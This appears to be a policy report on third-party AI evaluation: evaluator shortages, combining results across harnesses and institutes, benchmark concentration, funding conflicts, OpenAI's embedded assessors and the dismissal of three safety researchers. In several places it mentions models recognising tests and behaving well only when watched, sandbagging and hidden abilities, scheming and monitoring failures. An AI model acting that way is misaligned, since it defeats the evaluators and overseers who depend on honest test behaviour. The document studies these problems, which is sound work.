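If skilled people are scarce, AI agents could do some of their work. They can write variations on a prompt, run a test, read the transcripts and mark the answers. PaperBench's marking scheme has 8,316 criteria for 20 research papers, or about 416 per paper. One AI model marks a paper for $66 and another would cost about $830, so an evaluator who uses AI for marking must still decide how much accuracy to pay for.

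METR's test on training a small language model shows both the promise and the risk. To estimate how much work people had put into earlier improvements, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an estimate. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% increase in speed, though METR still called the figure very uncertain. In the same test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve the training, but careful checking showed that their gains were random noise.

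Agents did worse in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, where METR and Redwood found that the agents' analysis was often wrong or overconfident. An investigation is harder to automate than marking because there is no answer sheet. The agent has to decide which events matter, and a person may need to check the original records to discover that a fluent explanation is false.

People's time can still limit testing when agents do most of the reading. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain real misbehaviour. An agent finds 90 of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others, or 495 transcripts. At 15 minutes each, a person would need about 146 hours to check the flagged transcripts, compared with 2,500 hours to read all 10,000. However, nobody would see the ten cases that the agent missed. To estimate how many it missed, the evaluator would also have to read a random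 sample of the unflagged transcripts.

Agents will therefore help organisations that already have someone able to check the work. A group without such a person would produce more reports but not know which to trust.

### Whether better science matters more than more tests

Some researchers doubt that more tests of the current kind would reveal much, whoever ran them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel said that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results vary more as testing moves from models to whole systems to groups of agents.

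Repeating a test doesn't fix flaws in its design. In the original version of the customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in the airline section. Running the test eight times would have produced the same false passes each time. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, while an error in the design stays the same. If a single run has a random error of 10 points and the design adds an error of 8, the total is √(10² + 8²), or 12.8 points. After 100 runs the total is √(1² + 8²), or 8.1, so the evaluator has spent 100 times as much to remove little more than a third of the error.

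Hugging Face reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has paused evaluations of new models to concentrate on reliability.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises METR's estimates of task length on similar grounds. The tasks have answers that a computer can mark, involve no other agents and seldom penalise mistakes, all of which METR acknowledges. Witkin also objects that the human timings come from a small, biased sample. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. A rise from 50% to 60% on a benchmark may be a much larger or smaller improvement than one from 80% to 90%, so scores can't show how much better a new model is.

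These objections count heavily against claims about how fast AI is improving. They matter less for tests of whether a model can break into a particular system, because one success shows that it can.

Models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them, which is a more serious worry. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that evaluators are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, 20 evaluators with equally recognisable tests could all report that it is safe.

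Conrad Stosz of Transluce nevertheless considers evaluations some of the best available evidence about the safety of AI models. Mallen, though cautious, thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems don't cheat on tasks to pursue very long-term goals. Current testing methods can therefore still answer important questions.

New organisations could also work on the problems the sceptics raise. Somebody has to find out why a test misleads, design one that a model doesn't recognise as a test, and check whether its results predict behaviour in ordinary use. University groups can do much of this on open models, without early access, a helpful-only version or an invitation from a developer. But the research is slow and requires skilled people, so good methods are scarce partly because there are too few people to develop them.

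### How to tell which limit matters most

Evaluators' complaints can't settle which shortage is the tightest, because one organisation may suffer from several at once. Evaluators could collect better evidence fairly cheaply:

| Possible limit | What to record | Sign that it holds testing back |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Tasks and repeats that evaluators drop because of cost | Groups that receive free credits soon complete more tests |
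| Money | Staff and finished assessments before and after a large donation | Both rise in the year after the money arrives |
| Skilled people | How long posts stay open, why candidates decline, where recruits worked before | Posts stay open at higher pay, or recruits come mainly from other evaluators |
| Test materials | Share of tasks the best models still fail, and the cost of each new task | Teams with staff and access have no test that is hard enough |
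| Reliability of AI agents | Mistakes people find in a random sample of the agents' work | Checking takes almost as long as doing the work by hand |
| Evaluation science | How well results before release predict failures afterwards | More runs give steadier scores but no better predictions |

Short testing windows and shared access would distort the comparison, so evaluators would have to record those too. If a team finished few tests because it had only four days with a model, we could not judge its budget from the number of tests.

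METR's new money is an early chance to try this. If METR published how many assessments it finished, how many requests it turned down and how long its job openings stayed unfilled, others could see within a year or so whether the $71 million had bought more testing. The smaller grants to FAR.AI and Apart Research would be a useful comparison if both organisations reported the same figures.

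## Whether results from many evaluators can be combined

If more organisations test a model, somebody has to combine their results into one judgement about it. That is hard even when two groups run what looks like the same test. The language model LLaMA 65B has reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to different harnesses, the software that puts questions to a model and marks the answers. Averaging the scores would give about 56, which is not the model's score under either harness.

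Some differences between evaluators' results come only from how they calculate the score. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 if the tester divides its total error by the number of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and 8.79 if the tester divides by the number of words. A reader who has both counts can convert one score into the other, but no such conversion exists when two evaluators gave the model different instructions or tools.

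### One model under different settings

In July 2025, a group of government AI institutes ran an exercise to find out how much such choices matter. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the exercise's hacking tests of two open models, called Model E and Model F. The tasks came from two benchmarks, Intercode with 79 tasks and Cybench with 40 harder ones. The models tried each task ten times, and the testers changed one setting at a time.

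| What the testers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode tasks with the standard prompt, and 62 to 63% with two more structured ones |
| Tools | Without the tool for running Python, the models found other ways to run it, but token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F |
| Number of attempts | Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others; for Model F it was 45 |
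| Temperature (how random the output is) | Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings |
| Limit on text | Doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens added almost no successes |

A statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect from the prompts or from removing a tool, so those differences could be due to chance. The temperature effect on Model E was significant, although the report's list of key findings mistakenly attributes it to Model F. The choice of benchmark mattered more than any setting. Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode but about 10.5% of Cybench, so two evaluators could report hacking success rates 57 percentage points apart for the same model without either making an error.

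Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets and how the evaluator scores them. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task each time it tries. An evaluator who reports the average will report a 20% success rate. One who counts the task as solved if any of ten attempts works has an 89% chance of recording a success. Counting any success suits a test of what a patient attacker could do, while the average suits a customer who needs the system to work every time.

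Scoring also caused disagreement in another part of the exercise, where two different models, A and B, worked as agents on tasks involving fraud or sensitive information. Two AI judges and human annotators marked the same transcripts. One AI judge disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account. The humans considered this request malicious, but the AI judges considered it harmless. In other tasks, an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Some AI judges passed it because it had not finished the task, but the humans counted starting the task as a failure.

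### What the government institutes did together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has published three joint exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each of the ten member institutes had done and found no later joint exercise.

The United States, the UK and Singapore led the first exercise, a pilot. The second covered cybersecurity and tests in several languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists nine participants in the language tests: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The languages included Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The same nine participants took part in the third exercise, on AI agents.

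The nine participants in the third exercise divided the work rather than each running an independent test. Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks, once for each combination of model and language. France and South Korea ran variations. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests. Other institutes translated tasks, marked transcripts or analysed results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises, and the documents can't show whether the two countries chose this role.

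The institutes' knowledge of languages still improved the results. On average, Model A behaved safely in about 46% of the fraud and leak tasks and Model B in about 23%. On leaks, Model B appeared eight percentage points safer in Farsi than in English. Canada's team read the transcripts and found many more failed tool calls in Farsi. They suspected that the model was worse at carrying out malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. Anyone who combined the pass rates without reading the transcripts would have mistaken these failed attempts for safe behaviour.

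The AI judges disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An organisation without speakers of those languages could have relied on the judges without noticing these disagreements.

The national teams didn't always report the same figure for the same result. Model A's pass rate in English is 57.1% in Canada's section of the report and 60% in France's. The difference may only reflect how the teams counted responses that nobody could classify. For the hacking tests, the institutes agreed on a common set-up and then divided the variations among themselves, so the exercise can't show how far their results would differ if each ran an identical test separately.

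They have made more progress on method. UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises what members agreed around a meeting in San Diego in 2025:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they build or run it.
- They should report each evaluation separately, with enough detail for others to repeat it.
- They should check the quality of their results, for example by analysing transcripts, and estimate the uncertainty.
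- Evaluations should take different languages and cultures into account.

Members did not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be, or on how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it. The points they did agree on would make results easier to compare, but they include no rule for weighing one evaluator's result against another's.

Seah and colleagues also recommend quick trials to find the best settings for each model before the full test. This gives a better estimate of what a model can do. But if five evaluators each tune the settings separately, their scores will differ for reasons readers can't see unless all five publish their settings.

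### What a common format can repair

Every Eval Ever, the project that Batzner and colleagues describe, is a shared format for such details and a public database of results. Each record covers one evaluation run and has up to five parts:

1. who produced the result, and whether they are the developer, an outsider or the person submitting the record;
2. which model they tested and how they reached it;
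3. the settings, such as temperature;
4. the scores, whether high or low is better, and the uncertainty;
5. optionally, every question, answer and individual mark.

On 4 May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, converted from 31 formats. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports about 230,000 results and estimates that reproducing them could cost up to $370,000. A new organisation can check the database to avoid paying for a test that others have already run. If two results conflict, as with LLaMA, the database keeps both.

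Individual answers are especially useful for finding out why scores differ. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared each answer's score with the official record. On one benchmark, about 92% of the scores matched, which is consistent with ordinary randomness. On another, a model had scored zero in the official record because its answers were blank, but in the new run it produced text and earned a low score. On a third, the software had selected different questions under the same benchmark name, so the scores could not be compared. From the average scores alone, the researchers would have seen that the results differed but would have had to guess why.

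The format can't supply details that nobody recorded, and in 98% of the database's rows, the platform that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown. *Evaluation Cards*, which presents these results to readers, adds warnings about whether others could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether it is comparable with other scores. It reports that 96.5% of the results, grouped by model, benchmark and metric, lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers supplied none of these settings and the outsiders supplied 16.6% on average.

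There is also little to combine. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Among the rest, 7.2% had scores that differed between parties by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. That share rose to 52% (94 out of 181) among cases where different organisations had reported the same metric. The second figure is more relevant to combining results from different evaluators, but it comes from a small sample, and the threshold does not account for chance variation.

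Even a complete record won't show whether a test measures the right thing. Combining a virology score and a successful attack on safeguards into a single level of risk still takes judgement about how the two interact. Results from confidential tests of unreleased models can enter a public database only if somebody publishes them.

### When everybody uses the same tests

The easiest way to make results comparable is for everybody to use the same few benchmarks. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, studied how far this has already happened. They compared a database of 418 AI models with a public registry of 248 benchmarks, and gave each benchmark an authority score based on academic citations and on stars, which software developers use to bookmark projects on the code-sharing site GitHub:

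authority = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars)

They then divided each benchmark's score equally among the institutions whose researchers had written it. One institution held about 31% of all authority, and the top three held about 49%. Model building was less concentrated, with the most productive developer building about 17% of the models.

The exact degree of concentration is uncertain because an AI model inferred the researchers' institutions and some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to nearly 1 when one party holds almost everything, is 0.89 in the text but 0.675 in a table. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares, so a 31% share alone would contribute 0.096, but the paper gives a total of 0.042. Influence is uneven on any of these figures, but we shouldn't rely on a particular one.

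The researchers studied how concentration arises by simulating 10,000 steps. At each step, one evaluator either published a new benchmark or chose an existing one. Popular benchmarks attracted more users, but heavy use also made a benchmark less attractive because models might have been tuned to it. When almost nobody published new benchmarks, one benchmark came to dominate, however strong the penalty for heavy use. A small supply of new benchmarks was enough to prevent this.

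The paper puts the turning point at about a one in 10,000 chance of a new benchmark appearing at each step, which would add only one on average over the whole run. It also reports that the concentration index then fell below 0.2, which requires at least six benchmarks. One new benchmark seems unlikely to have such an effect, so the simulation is better evidence that new benchmarks reduce concentration than of how many are needed.

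Cebrian and colleagues conclude that concentrated influence helps people compare and reproduce results but also creates path dependence, in which a benchmark that becomes popular early stays in use and steers research towards whatever it measures. They infer the benefit from the pattern of influence and don't measure whether comparisons became more accurate.

Their study is about benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether a few evaluators do most of the testing, since many organisations could run one institution's benchmark and a single evaluator could write several. But it suggests that recruiting more evaluators may add little variety if they all choose the same popular tests. Groups that write new tests, as the students behind AI4Math did, add variety but make results harder to compare.

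### Five evaluators and one flaw

A group of evaluators is more likely to find a flaw if its members run different tests. If five evaluators each have a 30% chance of finding the flaw, at least one will find it 83% of the time when their chances are independent, but only 30% of the time when all five run the same test and get the same result.

Variety also produces more false alarms. Suppose each evaluator has a 5% chance of reporting a flaw that isn't there. Five independent evaluators will raise at least one false alarm 23% of the time, compared with 5% if they all run the same test with the same outcome. Somebody has to investigate these alarms, and the amount of work depends on how many suspected flaws are real. The table assumes that the evaluators test for 100 possible flaws and that the model has ten of them.

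| Arrangement | Real flaws reported | False alarms | Reports to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same test, same outcome | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Independent tests, investigate every alarm | 8.3 | 20.4 | About 29 |
| Independent tests, investigate only if two evaluators agree | 4.7 | 2.0 | About 7 |

Requiring two independent alarms before counting a flaw finds more real flaws than running the same test five times, and leaves slightly less work afterwards. But it also discards almost half the real flaws the evaluators found. When one METR researcher discovered the fault in Anthropic's monitoring, no second evaluator had reported it, so requiring agreement would have meant ignoring the finding.

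Following up every alarm would keep most of these discoveries. If a careful second check confirmed 90% of real flaws and wrongly confirmed 5% of false alarms, the 29 investigations would leave about 7.5 real flaws and one false alarm. At three days each, they would take 87 working days, probably from the experienced people who are already in short supply. Findings that are easy to demonstrate would take less time to check. A developer can try a reported jailbreak in minutes, whereas a claim that a model hides its abilities may need weeks of further tests.

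Repeating the same test can reveal a faulty run, such as the blank answers that Batzner and colleagues found, but it doesn't usually reveal a faulty design. The instructions for one Intercode task were to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually called "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Five evaluators using that task could all have underestimated the model, and their agreement would have made the wrong result more convincing.

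A sensible division of work would give most evaluators different tests for the same risk and repeat a test exactly only when the result could change a decision. Some organisation would also have to keep staff free for follow-up. Under the 2023 proposal for a consortium, several evaluators would have recommended approval or rejection, so the consortium would have needed a rule for mixed verdicts. Counting votes would be a poor rule, because an attack that one evaluator has shown to work is still a risk even if four others find nothing.

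### Testing the evaluators with planted flaws

The 83% in the example holds only if the evaluators' results are independent, and real evaluators' results are only partly independent. A blind test could measure how much their results overlap. The organisers would plant known flaws in some models, leave others unchanged, and give all of them to several evaluators without revealing which had been altered. The evaluators would have equal time and access and could not share their findings with each other.

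Suppose there are 20 planted flaws and each of five evaluators finds six. If their methods are independent, they should find about 17 different flaws between them. If they all find the same six, four evaluators have added nothing. A combined total of nine would suggest that a sixth evaluator with similar methods would add little, and that the money would be better spent on a different kind of test. The unchanged models would show how many false alarms each evaluator raises.

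In a second round, all the evaluators could run the same test. Any differences in their results would then come from how they ran it or from the model's randomness. The organisers could estimate that randomness by having each evaluator run the test several times.

*AuditBench* and the sandbagging exercise came close to this design, but the first used a single AI agent and the second a single team, so neither could measure how much different evaluators' findings overlap. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training, which is a reason to include flaws that developers have already found in their own retired models.

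If a developer gave a retired model to several teams to compare levels of access, it could also collect this evidence with little extra work. It would need to keep each team's full list of findings, including false alarms, because totals alone would not show whether the teams had found the same flaws.

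## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Five evaluators with different methods will probably find more flaws than one, but the public learns of a flaw only if somebody reports it. An evaluator that hopes to test a developer's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Adding evaluators could weaken or strengthen that incentive, depending largely on who chooses and pays them.

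### Why evaluators want to stay welcome

No law requires a developer to let outsiders test a model before release, so it can stop inviting an evaluator without giving a reason. The evaluator would then no longer get early results, and might lose the donors and recruits that such results attract. It therefore takes a risk whenever it publishes a harsh finding, disputes a redaction or insists on another week of testing. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blames this dependence for short testing windows and limited access, and he told Axios that expensive benchmarks also feel "downstream of this problem".

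His claim is most convincing for testing windows and access. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra for four days instead of the agreed five, and refusing would have left it with none. But a developer racing a competitor might offer only a week even to an evaluator it needed, so dependence is unlikely to be the whole cause. Dependence explains expensive benchmarks less well, because an unpublished software flaw is expensive for any buyer.

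Developers face pressure to let evaluators in, but they can still decide which ones. OpenAI linked its November programme to its commitments under the White House accord, and ITPro reports that California sued the company the same week over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

There is little direct evidence that evaluators soften their reports, partly because nobody can see which tests they chose not to run. Anthropic and OpenAI both made new agreements with METR in autumn 2026 after it had found fault with their work, which suggests that an evaluator can criticise developers and keep working with them. But a developer that dropped METR, one of the best-known evaluators, would have to answer questions from the press, while it could drop a small university group without anyone noticing.

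Evaluators may be drawn towards alarming results as well as lenient ones. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that developers can benefit from alarming results, because a model that could help with a cyberattack is evidently powerful. Developers can encourage such findings through the access they grant and the results they feature in system cards. An evaluator eager to please might therefore focus on what a model can do and spend less time on how often it misbehaves. Counting favourable and unfavourable reports wouldn't reveal this shift in focus.

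### More evaluators competing for the same invitations

Recruiting more evaluators can make each one more dependent on individual developers, unless the developers also take on more evaluators. Suppose six developers each work with two evaluators. If there are four evaluators, each works with three developers on average and would lose a third of its access if one dropped it. If there are 12, each works with one developer on average and could lose all its access by annoying that developer. For the 12 evaluators to average three developers each, every developer would have to work with six evaluators.

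Having more evaluators also makes a strict one easier to replace. Evaluators could protect themselves if they all refused to work below a common standard such as AEF-1, but a new group that needs its first invitation has the most reason to accept terms that fall short of it.

Competing for readers' trust could make evaluators stricter. When three evaluators test one model for the same risk and all publish their results, one that misses what the others found looks careless or timid. OpenAI's embedded programme creates little of this pressure because its four assessors mostly study different questions. A developer that wanted more of this pressure could give two assessors the same question.

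### How evaluators are paid now

| Source of money | Example | Where pressure could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | METR's commitments of about $71 million | Donors with strong views on AI policy |
| Fees from developers | Anthropic pays for the work of Faculty, Accenture's AI business | The developer under test |
| Free computing | OpenAI covers the computing costs of Transluce's assessment | The developer, which could withdraw it |
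| Investors | Vals AI's $40 million funding round | Investors who want the firm to win customers |
| Government | UK AISI | Ministers and budget cuts |

CNBC reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, and that METR and other nonprofits planned to use their own funds for embedded work at Anthropic. Developers do give METR free use of their models. If one of them stopped, METR could probably afford to pay, but a small group might have to stop testing.

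OpenAI offers every third-party assessor compensation, as direct payment, computing credits or both, though some decline it, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI argues that outside testing needs stable funding, and says that no payment depends on the results.

That promise protects the current fee but doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will be invited back. Suppose an evaluator charges $200,000 per model and expects to test four models a year for three years. OpenAI would owe the first $200,000 whatever the report concluded, but a harsh report might put the other $2.2 million at risk. An evaluator that refuses fees avoids this financial risk, though it can still lose access.

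Readers may also struggle to find out who was paid what. Under the sample contract terms OpenAI published with its policy, the agreement's own terms are confidential information. An evaluator bound by that clause would need OpenAI's permission to disclose its fee.

Commercial evaluators depend on customers, and some of the best customers are the companies they test. Anthropic said in its September announcement that it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, which a start-up might not be, but a big firm may have other services to sell to the same client. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie recall in Tech Policy Press that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited,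 and ignored signs of fraud.

Koivula and Tlaie also warn about personal conflicts of interest. A researcher who moves from a developer to an evaluator may hold shares in the developer that she can't yet sell, and another may hope for a job at the company he is assessing. Neither problem appears in the evaluator's accounts, and recruiting more staff from developers could make both more common.

Philanthropy avoids fees, but Leicht notes that the donors behind many prominent evaluators also fund policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations. These groups are in effect seeking work for organisations with the same backers. He would like evaluators to become ordinary service firms, with governments or civil society groups as clients. This would separate the people who sell tests from those who call for them, though somebody would still have to fund the clients.

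### Payment and selection in OpenAI's embedded programme

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce and its staff accept no payment. OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace during the six-week pilot, which begins in early December 2026. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

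Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that doesn't resolve a dispute, Transluce can raise it with the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted report.

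These terms guard well against hidden interference, but they don't remove Transluce's incentive to secure further work. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the next assessment.

Goodfire, which will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, has a more commercial position. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire might one day receive another, so it has more at stake than its fee.

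Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI that tested training methods meant to prevent scheming. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training encourages bad behaviour. The earlier work should help its team know where to look, but it also means Apollo will be assessing a company it has worked with on preventing such behaviour.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* addresses some of these problems with protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But OpenAI also influences which questions assessors ask. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a September document in which the company named four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. One area is whether the evidence in its safety cases (structured arguments that an activity is safe enough) is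 sound, which invites real criticism. An assessor whose main worry fell outside the four areas would still have to persuade OpenAI to let it investigate.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had been involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

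Both men linked their dismissals to that kind of contact. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him, verbally and without details, was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real cause was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

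Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and later couldn't get the IT department to remove her access. All three called the company's explanations inadequate.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a 9 October statement in which the company's research leaders said their investigation had found a more extensive breach than the researchers' public letter suggested. The leaders did not say what the breach was, and they denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

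The two accounts partly overlap. OpenAI's wording implies that contact with an evaluator was part of its case, which leaves open whether the researchers shared something they shouldn't have. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed people said the researchers were alleged to have shared confidential information with an outside safety group. He says most commentators outside the company believed the researchers. Their belief reflects OpenAI's reputation more than any evidence about these cases, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

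In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also wanted written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Balesni had feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced on 16 November. Korbak was still dissatisfied. In a post quoted by Boise State Public Radio, he said that Altman's promise of employee-like access now looked like an "awkward overpromise".

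The dismissals could make evaluators' work harder even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. This account is second-hand and comes from a person in dispute with the company. But an engineer who doesn't know which conversation with METR might get him fired will probably say less. Written rules would be an easy remedy.

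### What changed when auditors in Gujarat stopped depending on factories

The best evidence on whether an evaluator's findings depend on who chooses and pays it comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules required certain factories to have an annual environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

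The sample was 473 factories. The researchers, working with the state's pollution regulator, assigned 233 at random to a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had several parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent staff returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the readings.
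- In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings clustered just below the limit, as if auditors had chosen a convenient number. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring more honest people does not fully explain the change.

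Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, this would move a typical factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The heaviest polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can corrupt a whole system and that a regulator can repair it. It doesn't show which change caused the improvement, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Random assignment without repeat checks might have achieved much less.

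Several features of the experiment would be hard to copy in AI testing. Factories were legally required to accept an audit, and the regulator could punish them. An AI developer could refuse an evaluator it disliked, or reject the team on security grounds. Gujarat also had enough auditors for random assignment to work. If only two organisations can test a model for a biological risk, and one is busy while the other has taken fees from the developer, a random draw offers no real choice.

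A more basic difficulty is that AI tests are harder to repeat than pollution tests. Anyone with the right instrument can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant against the same legal limit. Checking an AI test requires another qualified team with access to the same unreleased model and, often, to secret questions. If the second team got a different score, the cause might be a different prompt or harness rather than dishonesty.

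A coordinator could get part of the benefit by asking a second team to re-mark a random sample of the first team's transcripts. The second team would need no further access to the model and would see only some of the questions. This check would catch an evaluator who described dangerous answers as harmless, but not one who avoided asking the dangerous questions.

### A fund that chooses and pays

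Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in July 2025, also based on a central pool. They model the wider system on Germany's TÜV inspection associations. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded the first one after a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865.

The leading AI companies would provide most of the money, possibly with help from philanthropy, but the fund would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so contributions would rise with spending. At the spending levels of the time, between $19 billion and $100 billion per company, each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what a large American company pays for its financial audit.

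An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an independent assessor, based on experience and security practices, and keep a list of approved methods. A second person would check important work. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face penalties. The fund would rotate assessors after a set period so that none grew too close to one company.

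The protected channel would not have covered the three OpenAI researchers, because it is for assessors and they worked for the developer. Extending it to staff who speak to assessors would be sensible.

Rotating evaluators would waste much more time in embedded work than in short tests through an API. If a new embedded team needs three months to learn a company's systems and must leave after two years, it spends an eighth of its stay learning them.

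The most doubtful part of the proposal is its plan to start the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. Koivula and Tlaie want the Forum to bring together the founding members and provide the first money, perhaps by enlarging its existing AI Safety Fund. Even with a separate nonprofit in charge, the Forum's members could influence who runs the fund and which assessors qualify, and could stop contributing after a run of bad reports. Koivula and Tlaie cite the Meridian Institute, which initially operated the AI Safety Fund independently, but assessors would know that such an arrangement can change.

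Contributions fixed for several years and a board with a majority from outside the industry would help. But Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that evaluators who rely on large developers for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff" unless government oversees them. A compulsory levy would be harder for a developer to cut off, but it would need legislation and would expose the fund to political pressure.

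The fund, like any coordinator without legal powers, couldn't make a developer admit the teams it paid. It could put idle evaluators to work only if developers agreed in advance to admit any qualified team it sent, except where they could show a specific security problem.

### A trial of independent assignment

A trial could show whether letting developers choose their evaluators affects the findings of AI testing. A coordinator would first agree a list of qualified evaluators with several developers, then divide a series of small assessments at random into two groups. Each assessment might cover one risk in one model. In one group the developer would choose an evaluator from the list, and in the other the coordinator would draw one by lot. Evaluators in both groups would get the same time, access, publication rights and pay, which would come from a central pool.

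The trial would need at least two or three rounds. Evaluators feel pressure to please developers because they hope to be invited back, so developers in the first group would have to see each report before choosing whom to invite next. A single round on a retired model might find no difference because evaluators would have no future invitation to lose.

The organisers would also need accurate information about each model to check the reports against, like the repeat readings in Gujarat. They could plant flaws in the models and have reviewers compare each evaluator's transcripts with its final report, without telling the reviewers how the evaluator was chosen. They would mainly measure how often an evaluator missed a planted flaw, or found one but left it out of the report or played it down. The number of alarming findings would be a poor measure, since an evaluator might exaggerate a model's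 abilities to please its developer.

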